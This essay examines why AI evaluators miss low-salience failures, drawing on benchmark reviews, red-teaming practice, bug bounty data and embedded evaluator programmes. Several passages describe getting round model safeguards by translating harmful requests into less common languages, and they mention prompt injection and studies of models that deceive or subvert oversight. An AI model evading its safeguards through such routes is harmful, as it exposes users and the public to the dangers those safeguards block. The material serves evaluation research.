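# Finding AI failures that evaluators have no reason to look for

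## What is a low-salience AI behaviour, and how does any behaviour come to be examined?

AI evaluation means testing what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. The companies that build AI systems do much of this work, and government institutes, university groups and specialist firms also do some of it. They cannot test everything, because a general-purpose assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT will help with tasks as different as a wedding speech and a court ruling, in dozens of languages. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, conclude that this variety makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every way a system could fail. Evaluators therefore have to choose what to test, and much of a system's behaviour goes untested.

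A *low-salience behaviour* is something an AI system does that evaluators have no particular reason to examine, whether or not it is rare or harmful. Salience depends on the evaluators' situation, so a newspaper story can make a behaviour salient without any change to the system.

A *domain* is a bounded area of use in one language, such as one country's land law or one branch of veterinary medicine. The definition includes language because an assistant may handle a subject well in English and badly in Latvian. *Coverage* is the share of a system's domains of use and kinds of behaviour that some evaluation has examined. *Exposure* is how often people meet a behaviour in real use, and it can be high even in a domain with no coverage.

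Most low-salience behaviours are harmless. An assistant may favour one of two Latvian synonyms, or list the salt before the flour in its recipes, and evaluators are right to leave such things alone. But nobody has sorted the unexamined behaviours, so the few harmful ones are mixed in with a very large number that do not matter.

### An invented example from land law

In this invented example, a country of two million people has its own language and its own land code. The land registry rules against a farmer in a boundary dispute, and the farmer has 15 days to appeal. The farmer asks an AI assistant about the deadline in the local language, and it answers 30 days, perhaps because that is the limit in a larger neighbouring country whose law makes up more of the assistant's training text. The assistant answers the same question correctly in English. The farmer files on day 22, and the court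 rejects the appeal as late.

Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get round an AI model's safeguards by writing in a language that is uncommon in its training data. This supports the example's gap between languages only indirectly, because the finding concerns refusals and not legal facts.

By contrast, developers expect requests for instructions for making a biological weapon, and test for them before release. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Even here attention has been patchy. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber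 terrorism. Still, there is a community of people whose job is to think about weapons requests, and no one has that job for the farmer's deadline.

### Prominence, rarity, severity and recognisability

Salience is how much reason evaluators have to look at a behaviour. It is different from how common the behaviour is, though people easily confuse the two. Requests for weapons instructions are presumably a tiny fraction of what people type into chatbots, yet evaluators watch few things more closely. An assistant might also have a habit that turns up in millions of conversations a day, such as favouring certain given names in the stories it writes, without giving evaluators any reason to look at it.

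How rare a failure is also depends on which conversations are counted. The wrong deadline appears in a tiny share of all conversations, but it may appear every time someone asks about appeals in the local language.

Severity, the amount of harm a behaviour causes when it occurs, is the best justification for its prominence. A working weapon could kill thousands of people, while a missed appeal loses one family a strip of land, so a team with a single week of testing time has a good case for spending it on the weapon. But losing a field or a house is also grave for the household, and harm of that size can recur many times without anyone outside the country hearing of it.

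Evaluators may also not recognise a failure when they see it. Software testers use the word *oracle* for a dependable way to tell whether a given output is a failure. A calculator is an oracle for multiplication. For the farmer's deadline, the oracle is the current land code or a local lawyer, and anyone without access to either would find "30 days" as plausible as "15 days". Some failures are hard to recognise because the answer is pleasant. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

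Any of these properties can change without changing the others, so "rare", "minor" and "overlooked" are not interchangeable. The land-law error is rare across all use, serious for the person it affects, hard for an outsider to recognise, and of no interest to evaluators.

### Four routes to examination

People examine a behaviour because someone suspects it, because someone pays them to find it, because a rule requires the test, or because a user comes across it by chance. These reasons overlap, since a company may well suspect the same behaviour that a regulator wants it to test for.

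#### Suspicion

Much organised testing starts from a suspicion. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Somebody has to write the questions and the answer key, so a benchmark covers a domain only after someone has thought of it and judged it worth testing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, classed 170 of them as tests of risks that were already known and monitored.

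*Red teaming* means deliberate attempts by people or programs to make a system fail. The US military used the term in the 1960s for exercises that modelled Soviet behaviour. Red teamers can still miss neglected areas, even though they can change direction as they go and a fixed test cannot. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six publicly reported exercises. Developers deliberately gave some of these a broad target, hoping that testers would spread out. However, some testers with little time kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easy to produce. Feffer and colleagues warn that areas which take more work to attack may remain completely untested.

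Six exercises from the early years of chatbots are limited evidence, and the companies behind most of them disclose only part of what they do. Still, the incentive is easy to understand, because a tester with only an hour will look where they expect to get results.

A researcher may well suspect that assistants do worse in small languages, but that suspicion is too general to lead them to the farmer's deadline, which is one time limit in one land code. Before writing any questions, someone would have to choose this statute over thousands of others.

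#### Payment

*Vulnerability disclosure* means reporting a security weakness to the people responsible for a product so they can fix it, usually before telling the public. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on AI misuse, observed that this norm relies on goodwill and social incentives, and that some software vendors also offer cash. A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws within a published scope. In 2018 it was unclear whether bounties would extend to AI.

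Some AI companies have set up programmes for reporting problems, with an emphasis on security. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI problems, and lists Anthropic's HackerOne, Google's AI and OpenAI's Bugcrowd programmes as covering vulnerabilities. Google directs complaints about content to separate channels.

The assistant gave a wrong deadline to someone who asked an ordinary question. This is not a security vulnerability, since there was no break-in or leak. Longpre and colleagues prefer the broader term *flaw*, which covers conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The wrong deadline would arguably count as a flaw, but a bounty hunter has to work within the published scope.

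A ministry or a large law firm might also pay for a check of the assistant's legal answers before relying on them. In a country of two million people, there may be too few such buyers to cover the cost of the check.

#### Rules

A rule can lead to a test that nobody would otherwise run. The test is often part of an *audit*, a formal review by insiders or outsiders of a system's performance and effects, or of an organisation's compliance with rules.

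The European Union sets out in unusual detail which risks developers should assess. Companies with the most advanced models can sign a voluntary code of practice as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. CSET notes that they have a strong incentive to sign, because regulators will presume that a company which follows the code complies with the law. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that deals with severe risks, requires signatories to always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This requirement gives signatories a reason to examine the weapons request.

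Signatories also commit to identifying further risks themselves, and their testing must include an open-ended part that looks for unexpected behaviour. But the commitment applies only to *systemic* risks, which the chapter defines as risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. The land code error doesn't fit this definition, because an older and weaker model could get the deadline just as wrong, and the damage stays within one small country, which may not even be in the EU.

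The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in certain sensitive uses, but the EU has postponed some of them until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Official evaluators are also scarce. The EU's evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who led the drafting of the chapter called for 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit, even though they assumed the chapter's obligations would fall on only about 5 to 15 companies.

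#### Accident

Users see far more of an assistant's behaviour than testers do, and developers depend on what users see. Longpre and colleagues argue that companies cannot identify all the critical flaws in their own systems, particularly when people use those systems in settings that nobody considered during development.

Several things have to happen, though, before a user's bad experience reaches someone who can act on it. The farmer has to realise that the assistant was wrong, and may instead blame the court, the registry or a faulty memory. The farmer then has to decide that a mistake about a deadline is worth reporting to a foreign company, and find a place to report it. Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report.

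If the report does arrive, it goes to *triage*, where someone at the company decides whether it is valid, how serious it is and who should act on it. That person probably can't read the language or the land code, so they have one complaint about one number and no correct answer to check it against. The report may also lack details. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most reporting systems collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to an open text box.

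The error can therefore escape all four routes, but it might not. A local lawyer who uses the assistant every day might notice the wrong deadline within a week and complain in public, which would make the behaviour salient. Nothing in the present arrangements makes this likely, and a developer who hears no complaints has learned little. Bengio and colleagues write of red teaming that the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low.

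### Why scale matters

OpenAI reported more than 1 billion weekly active ChatGPT users in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). If only one in 100,000 of them uses it in a particular domain, that is still more than 10,000 people.

Not all of the 10,000 are at risk. Suppose a tenth of them ask about an appeal deadline in a given year, and the assistant gets it wrong half the time. That makes 500 wrong deadlines a year. Many of those people will also consult a lawyer or file early anyway, so the number who lose an appeal could be a few dozen or fewer. That is a modest harm for one domain, and it would be hard to justify moving a tester from weapons to this problem.

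The case for concern depends on how many such domains there are, and nobody has counted them. If there were 1,000 domains of this size with no users in common, they would have 10 million users between them, or 1% of the total. The great majority of those people would be getting good answers, but it is an open question which domains are the exceptions.

Shared models add to the problem. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can spread to every product that depends on it. Lawyers also get deadlines wrong, but they tend to make different mistakes, so a client can check one lawyer's answer with another. If the farmer's bank and the local legal-aid charity both run their chatbots on the model that gave the first answer, those chatbots may give the same 30-day deadline.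 A correction by the developer could in principle reach all these products at once, although Bengio and colleagues caution that repairs after deployment are difficult because they disrupt the services that rely on the model.

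## Which behaviours do AI benchmarks and red teams test?

Published safety benchmarks mostly test for harms that researchers have already documented. The best evidence is *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks by a team from the Technical University of Munich and Cornell University. The team searched the titles and abstracts of preprints and papers from leading AI conferences for "benchmark" combined with words such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". It kept papers in English that introduced a safety benchmark, and classified the benchmarks by hand.

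The coding uses the Rumsfeld matrix, a grid that sorts risks by whether evaluators are aware of them and whether they understand them. It is named after the former US defence secretary who spoke of "unknown unknowns".

| Category | Meaning | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented failures that people already monitor | 170 | ToxiGen, which measures toxic text with established prompts |
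| Known unknowns | Problems that people expect but do not fully understand | 33 | GPTFuzz, which varies prompts automatically to find new ways round safeguards |
| Unknown knowns | Problems documented in other research but usually left out of safety testing | 5 | CARNOVEL, which tests performance in situations unlike the training data |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 | LLMArena, which reveals harmful behaviour when several AI agents interact |

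The review also reports that only 72 benchmarks "explicitly specify the risks they uncover". The phrase is ambiguous, but the coding notes define it as naming the risks that a benchmark does not cover. On that reading, 72 benchmarks have a clear statement of their gaps, and the other 138 have a partial statement or none.

Most of the tests have a simple format. The team found that 143 of them test a model on single exchanges, so they would miss an error that appears only after several messages.

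### How much the counts prove

The figure of 170 out of 210 is a count of benchmarks, so it does not measure the share of testing effort that goes to known risks. A benchmark may be a few hundred prompts that a student wrote in a month or a project that took a large team years. Developers may run some benchmarks on every new model and never run others. The count also leaves out private tests and most red teaming.

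The 81% figure also can't be generalised to all safety benchmarks, because the team did not draw a random sample. It coded benchmarks in batches until new batches stopped revealing new patterns, at about 160 benchmarks, then continued to 210 as a check. This is a reasonable way to learn what kinds of weakness exist, but it gives poor estimates of how common each one is. The team describes the exact counts as indicative trends.

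The categories also depend on judgement. One researcher coded each benchmark, another checked the result, and they settled disagreements by discussion, but they didn't publish how often they agreed. Some of their choices are debatable. For example, HarmBench and JailbreakBench both test whether an attacker can get a model to comply with harmful requests, yet the team put HarmBench among the known unknowns and JailbreakBench among the known knowns. Moving such benchmarks would change the 170 and 33 counted in these two categories, but would probably leave the other two categories small.

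The figure for unforeseen behaviour is only two partly because a benchmark's designer fixes the scoring rule in advance. A benchmark can therefore capture unforeseen behaviour only if its method can produce surprises, as when several agents interact freely or a language model writes the test questions. People looking for surprises may work mainly outside benchmarks, and this review would not find that work.

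The review's search terms may also have missed tests that aren't labelled as safety tests, such as a plain test of legal knowledge, so a benchmark for land law could exist. The review does include tests in Chinese, Korean, French and Filipino, many of them about social bias.

A topic can also have many benchmarks that test it in similar ways. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Nine were mainly about the safety of several agents working together. All nine ran in closed test environments with restricted tools, and only two scored safety and usefulness together.

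Even with these caveats, the review suggests that researchers who publish safety benchmarks mostly test for harms that existing tests already cover, and that few publish methods for finding new harms.

### How red teams choose their targets

A red team usually begins with a *threat model*, which CSET defines as a description of the AI system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise. The threat model determines which tests are in scope and what counts as a harmful answer. CSET compares this with a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank is worried about burglars, it gives the team lockpicks, and if it is worried about someone talking their way in, it gives them staff files. A team with lockpicks will learn little about whether someone could persuade a clerk to open the door.

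One of CSET's examples, taken from a real exercise, is close to the farmer's problem. Its threat model describes a general chatbot that gives false legal information to ordinary users, who may then face penalties for relying on it in court. So at least one red team has had a reason to examine legal answers. It is still unclear which country's law the testers tried, and testers will presumably start with laws they can read. CSET lists refusing to give legal advice and pointing to reputable sources as possible defences, but an assistant could send the farmer to a reputable source and still give the wrong deadline.

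A red team's threat model depends on who pays for it. In an account of a workshop on AI testing, CSET notes that companies organising a red team predict how their models might affect the world, and that these predictions shape who joins the team and which scenarios it tries. A company with a commercial product may worry about false answers and banned content. Organisations concerned with national security look mainly for society-wide harm, and their concerns drove earlier red teaming for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

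Many exercises also take their targets from policies, giving testers a list of things the model is not supposed to do. For example, the designers of the benchmark AIR 2024 built their list of risks from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They compared it with three earlier benchmarks and found that even the broadest covered only 71% of the detailed categories. The gaps included discrimination against protected groups. Checking benchmarks against written rules is therefore a good way to find omissions, provided that a regulator or company has already written a rule that covers them.

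The available software further limits which behaviours get tested. CSET surveyed 23 tools for red teaming and related evaluation, 18 of which could run tests directly on a model. Some have a built-in threat model. Garak, for example, focuses on prompt injection, in which an attacker uses abnormal prompts to make a model disregard its earlier instructions. Other tools, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, let testers define their own threat model but require them to supply the test data and write code. A land lawyer who cannot program could therefore run only the tests that toolmakers had already devised.

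More than half of the tools used an AI system to score the answers, and CSET found none that explicitly provided for human scoring. CSET warns that an AI scorer may not catch another AI's mistake. If the scorer had also learned the neighbouring country's 30-day limit, it would mark the answer given to the farmer as correct.

### Language and jurisdiction

Threat models also reflect where their writers live and work. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, uses the term *threat-model coverage gap* for the difference between the people a threat model is written for and the people who use the system. Gaikwad argues that the standard benchmarks assume English, US and UK law, and Western institutions. On this view, automated red teaming cannot close the gap, because searching a list of harms faster does not reveal which harms are missing from it.

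Gaikwad supports this with cases from other fields. Academic cryptographers used to judge systems by their mathematics, but a 1993 survey found that almost all cash machine fraud came from faulty implementation, poor deployment and human procedures. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices gave normal readings despite dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. In both cases, the original tests were sound for what they covered, but people outside the usual group of testers had to find the failures they didn't cover.

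These cases show that such gaps can last for decades. To find out whether a current AI model has one, Gaikwad ran a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. Gaikwad used software to translate 100 harmful requests from HarmBench into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and another AI model labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. Gaikwad then dropped the 25 copyright requests because they turned out to measure ability, since the model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones.

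The remaining 75 requests drew no unsafe answers in English. In each of the five other languages they drew between 5 and 8, for a total of 35 out of 375 (9.3%). If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1 time in 800, according to Gaikwad's statistical test. The test treats the answers as independent, but the same 75 requests appear in every language, so the evidence is probably weaker than this figure implies. The model failed on 24% of one group of Yoruba requests, but no Yoruba speaker checked the six answers behind that rate. Gaikwad presents the experiment as an existence proof, and it is reasonable evidence that this model refuses less reliably outside English.

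The experiment is much weaker evidence for the larger claim, because it translated an existing list of harms and so could not reveal any that the list had left out. It also did not involve any laws. Gaikwad says it would count against the theory if an automated attacker confined to an English-centred list found local harms as often as evaluators who know the place, but the experiment did not test this.

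Other studies that Gaikwad cites add a little evidence. UbuntuGuard, a benchmark built from queries by 155 African specialists, found that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages. Another study reported up to 195% more safety failures outside English, but it compared long conversations in other languages with single exchanges in English, so some of the difference may come from conversation length.

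Gaikwad also considers the objection that developers will repair these failures once users report them. There are signs that they do. In 2023, researchers bypassed GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by using other languages. The rate in the new experiment was 9.3%, though the models and methods differ too much to compare the two directly. Gaikwad replies that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so harms elsewhere are less likely to reach developers.

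In the farmer's case, experiments give some support to the theory's claims about language, but its claims about law still rest mostly on analogy.

### What official and company frameworks ask for

The EU's code of practice names four risks, including large-scale cyberattacks, and requires signatories to look for others. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories compile a list from broad types of risk, including risks to public health, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. The examples range from major accidents to damage to democratic processes.

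A company has to test for the risks on the named list, such as cyberattacks, whether or not anyone there is worried about them. It also has to look for risks beyond the list, but it tests for a problem under "fundamental rights" only after someone has thought of that problem and judged it serious enough to count as systemic. A pattern of wrong legal advice across a hundred small countries might be more likely to count as systemic than one wrong deadline, if someone noticed the pattern.

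The code also mainly covers models, although people use them through products. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to providers of models, not of AI systems. Signatories accept that they should consider the software around a model where they can reasonably foresee it. They can foresee in general that a legal-aid charity might run a chatbot, but probably not the particular questions about land that its users will ask.

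Companies' own frameworks concentrate on similar dangers. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework for their most advanced models in 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, surveyed these policies and reported that they share commitments to evaluate and mitigate severe risks. Companies may also run other tests without publishing the results, such as checks of everyday accuracy in many languages, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

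The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* is narrower than the 2025 edition. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to focus on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues explain that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, can cover the broader concerns. This division is sensible if the other bodies do cover them. However, AI errors about a small country's land law could easily be left out of both, because they are too ordinary for the report and too specific for the other bodies.

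### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators gained much closer access to AI companies in the autumn of 2026. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive or undermine the people in charge of them, argued that such testing misses problems that arise during training or while a company uses a model internally.

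METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The trial concerned one kind of danger, misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions of sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

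OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, under agreed limits on access. They will study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

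Critics accepted the choice of evaluators but objected to the terms of their access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the partners credible and their investigations valuable, but concluded that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise.

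More access would not by itself widen the range of behaviours that evaluators test. The company decides which evaluators to admit and negotiates the rules, and the evaluators bring their own specialities. Apollo Research wants to study subversion, and would presumably still do so if OpenAI gave it full access. Users in small countries have no part in these negotiations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

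Some of the new arrangements could help with neglected areas. Transluce will examine the scope of OpenAI's tests as well as their quality, but only for alignment. Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly what limited its work, so readers should be able to tell which areas it examined and which it could not reach. Accenture, a consulting firm, advises businesses in many industries and may know more about everyday uses than a specialist in misalignment does. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building evaluation capacity, and a small part of that money could pay for many local lawyers.

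### The case for concentrating on a few harms

Evaluators have good reasons to put most of their effort into a short list of dangers, mainly the size of the possible harm. If, to use invented numbers, a year of testing lowered the chance of an attack that would kill a million people by 1 in 100,000, it would save ten lives on average. That would do more good than correcting one country's appeal deadlines. Nobody can measure such a small change in probability, but the example shows that when the potential loss is so large, even a tiny reduction in risk can justify testing.

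Developers also can't rely on trial and error to prevent catastrophes. If the assistant gives a wrong deadline, someone can complain, the developer can correct the error, and a court may be able to help the farmer. Bengio and colleagues warn that waiting for conclusive evidence of severe risks can leave society vulnerable to them.

The argument is stronger because of attackers. A person who wants to build a weapon will try one prompt after another until something works, so a weakness in that area is likely to be found and used. Nobody is searching for the flaw in the land-law answer, and it will hurt only people who happen to ask. Testers' time is also limited, as CSET notes, and few people have the expertise to judge whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen.

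This is a strong case for giving severe risks the largest share of the most specialised testers, but it does not explain the pattern in published benchmarks. Many of the 170 tests of known risks concern stereotypes or offensive language, which matter but are not catastrophes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity. A benchmark can address a grave danger without grading its severity, but the pattern looks more like the result of researchers building on familiar tests than of a deliberate choice to put the worst harms first.

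Scarcity is also complicated because testers are not interchangeable. A pathogen expert and a lawyer who can check a land code in its original language cannot do each other's work. Their tests compete for money and for the attention of the developer's staff, but not for the same testers' time.

Even an evaluator who cares only about catastrophes has a reason to test in languages other than English. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Swahili, an attacker needs only a translation program. Gaikwad's check covered six languages in about two hours on an ordinary computer, so adding languages to a test for severe harms can take little time and computing power, at least for a first look.

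## How do paid bug hunters choose what to examine?

Bug hunters have more freedom than most evaluators to choose what they examine. A red team works to a threat model, but a bug hunter can pick any organisation that offers a bounty and any part of its product within the published scope. Bounties usually pay only for results, so a week spent on sound code earns a hunter nothing. The records of these programmes show where skilled people look when they can choose and their income depends on the choice.

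### Why hunters move on

HackerOne runs bounty programmes for other organisations. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, collected the dates and amounts of rewards from 35 of its public programmes. Another 45 public programmes did not disclose detailed rewards, and HackerOne did not reveal how many private programmes it ran, so the sample consists of organisations that were unusually open about what they paid.

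Most programmes had a burst of discoveries within weeks of launch and then a long decline. Across the 35 programmes, the weekly number of rewarded bugs fell roughly as time to the power −0.4. On that curve, a programme gets about 40% as many discoveries in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth. But discoveries in Twitter's programme came at an almost steady rate, and those in the programme run by VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after it opened.

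A decline like this could mean that the easy bugs have run out or that the hunters have gone elsewhere. Maillart and colleagues connect the two explanations. Each bug that hunters find in a programme makes the next one harder to find, and later bugs earn more on average, but not by enough to make up for the extra difficulty, which gives hunters a reason to go elsewhere.

Suppose a hunter is certain to find a first bug worth $1,000, and each find multiplies the chance of finding another by 0.8 and the reward for it by 1.1. The expected payoff from each bug is the chance of finding it times the reward.

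| Bugs found so far | Chance of another | Reward for it | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 80% | $1,100 | $880 |
| 5 | 33% | $1,611 | $528 |
| 10 | 11% | $2,594 | $279 |

The expected payoff shrinks by 12% at each step, because 0.8 × 1.1 is 0.88. After ten steps it is about 28% of the original figure, even though the reward has more than doubled. A newly launched programme would offer the hunter $1,000 again. Even if learning the new product used up half of that, the hunter would do better to leave after the sixth bug, when the expected payoff from staying is $464. To keep the hunter, the original programme would have to raise its reward by 25% after every find, which would bring the reward for the eleventh bug to more than $9,300.

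Maillart and colleagues fitted a slightly different model, which multiplies the chance of reaching a given number of bugs by the total reward up to that point. Within a single programme, a hunter's total reward grew as the number of bugs to the power 1.40, while the chance of reaching that number fell as the power −1.85. Adding the exponents gives −0.45, so the expected payoff at a hunter's tenth bug is about 35% of the payoff at the first. For hunters who spread their work across all the programmes, the combined exponent is +0.19, and the payoff at the tenth bug is about 55% higher than at the first. These estimates leave out the cost of the hunters' time, for which there were no good data.

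Some direct evidence also suggests that hunters leave existing programmes for new ones. In the simplest version of the analysis, each launch on the platform was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at an existing programme. Bugs running out would not explain this, since a launch at one company doesn't remove flaws from another company's code. Maillart and colleagues predicted that older programmes would lose the most reports to new ones, but they lost fewer than younger programmes did, perhaps because they had fewer active hunters left to lose.

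Organisations with more web traffic also received more reports. Fame may attract hunters, although a busy website may simply have more code to attack.

New hunters seem to matter more than extra effort from existing ones. Programmes with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many discoveries, and each hunter found only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for an older theory that every tester has a particular mix of skills and habits, and so tries things that others would not. They recommend that platforms steer new hunters towards older programmes, which may still have many bugs that the previous hunters were poorly suited to find.

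### What higher rewards changed at Google

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in the most important group of services (Tier 0) went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important group stayed the same. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, used Google's internal records to measure what happened. All of them had posts at Google Research, which gave them data that outsiders lack but meant they were studying their own employer's programme.

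The records cover January 2023 to December 2024, 18 months before the change and six months from July onwards. After removing duplicates, Wang and colleagues had 957 vulnerabilities from 487 hunters. For comparison, they used two other Google programmes, one for abuse of its services and one for its open-source software. Published rewards in both had stayed about the same since 2022. These programmes contributed 367 vulnerabilities from 199 hunters.

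After the increase, the main programme received about 50 bugs a month, up from roughly 37. The clearest change was in Tier 0, which rose from a very small base of about six bugs in the 18 months before the increase (0.33 a month) to about 20 in the six months after it (3.33 a month). The number of reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 5.66 a month. The comparison programmes showed no statistically significant change.

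Economists measure this kind of response by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in quantity for each 1% change in price. The elasticity for all bugs was about 0.2, so doubling the average payment would bring in only about 20% more bugs. For Tier 0 bugs it was about 7, but there were so few of them that the plausible range is 2 to 32.

The evidence is weaker for the overall increase than for the increase in Tier 0 bugs and exceptional reports. Google launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted reports. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud bugs from the data, the total no longer rose significantly, but Tier 0 bugs and exceptional reports still did. The comparison programmes are also imperfect, because their average payment rose by 76% even though the published rewards had hardly changed. Nobody could measure how many bugs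 there were to find, and that number changes whenever Google releases new code.

Comparing veterans with newcomers helps explain the pattern. Veterans, who had submitted reports before July 2024, did not drive the rise in the total. They found more Tier 0 bugs than before, so they appear to have shifted their effort towards the targets that now paid more. The number of newcomers did not rise much, but a small group of them were unusually productive in their first six months. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether this group had come from other companies' programmes, in which case part of Google's gain would have been a loss for those companies.

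Many hunters seem to pay little attention to the listed rewards. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants are "incidental" researchers, who come across a bug during their ordinary work or hobbies and report it if the payment justifies the paperwork. Raising the reward further does little to change what they find. These researchers may be useful for finding bugs in neglected areas, since they don't choose where to look based on the reward.

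The study is good evidence that money can redirect skilled bug hunters within months. Here it drew them to services that Google already considered its most important. A large reward for flaws in an obscure product might work just as well, but Google would first have to decide that the product deserved one.

### Which bugs several people find

When two hunters independently report the same bug, their searches have overlapped. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) measured this overlap in two browsers, using 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. Each set of reports covers more than a decade.

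Hunters rediscovered about 9% of the vulnerabilities in the stable versions of each browser, which are the versions ordinary people use. Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days after the original report and then became rare. Atefi and colleagues conclude that a limited pool of bugs is quick to find, and that others may stay hidden for a long time. The 9% probably understates how much the searches overlap, because developers fix many bugs quickly and hunters can't rediscover a bug that has been fixed. Testers also use such overlaps to estimate how many flaws remain, which requires further assumptions.

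Duplicate reports typically earn nothing, so hunters have a reason to avoid crowded areas, but they don't avoid them completely. Rewards rise with severity, and in both browsers hunters rediscovered critical vulnerabilities more often than most others. They also repeatedly found low-severity bugs, perhaps because these are easy to spot. Bugs of moderate severity were among the least often rediscovered in both browsers, possibly because they are neither lucrative nor easy to find, though the study does not test that explanation.

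The hunters tended to find different flaws from the companies' own staff. In Firefox, hunters most often reported flaws in the part that handles the structure of web pages, while staff most often reported flaws in a component that speeds up JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. The two groups also differed in the types of coding error they found. So a bounty extends the range of a company's own testing, at least in products as popular as these.

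Atefi and colleagues then compared the bugs that hunters reported with those that attackers had used. In Chromium, the same component had the most bugs in both groups. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited XPConnect, which connects JavaScript to the browser's internal code, and where outside hunters reported relatively few bugs. This looks like a neglected area that attackers noticed first, although the Firefox comparison rests on only 18 exploited vulnerabilities, and Atefi and colleagues caution that the result may not generalise.

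### Software that few people search

Bounty records are a poor guide to software that hunters ignore, because they contain only what somebody looked for. A package with no reports may be sound, or nobody may have examined it.

Bug hunters' attention can be very uneven even within one product. In Chromium, 1,297 outside reporters reported flaws in stable versions and 198 reported flaws in development versions, the early releases that mostly testers use. Atefi and colleagues think hunters should spend more time on development versions, because bugs found there can be fixed before they reach most users.

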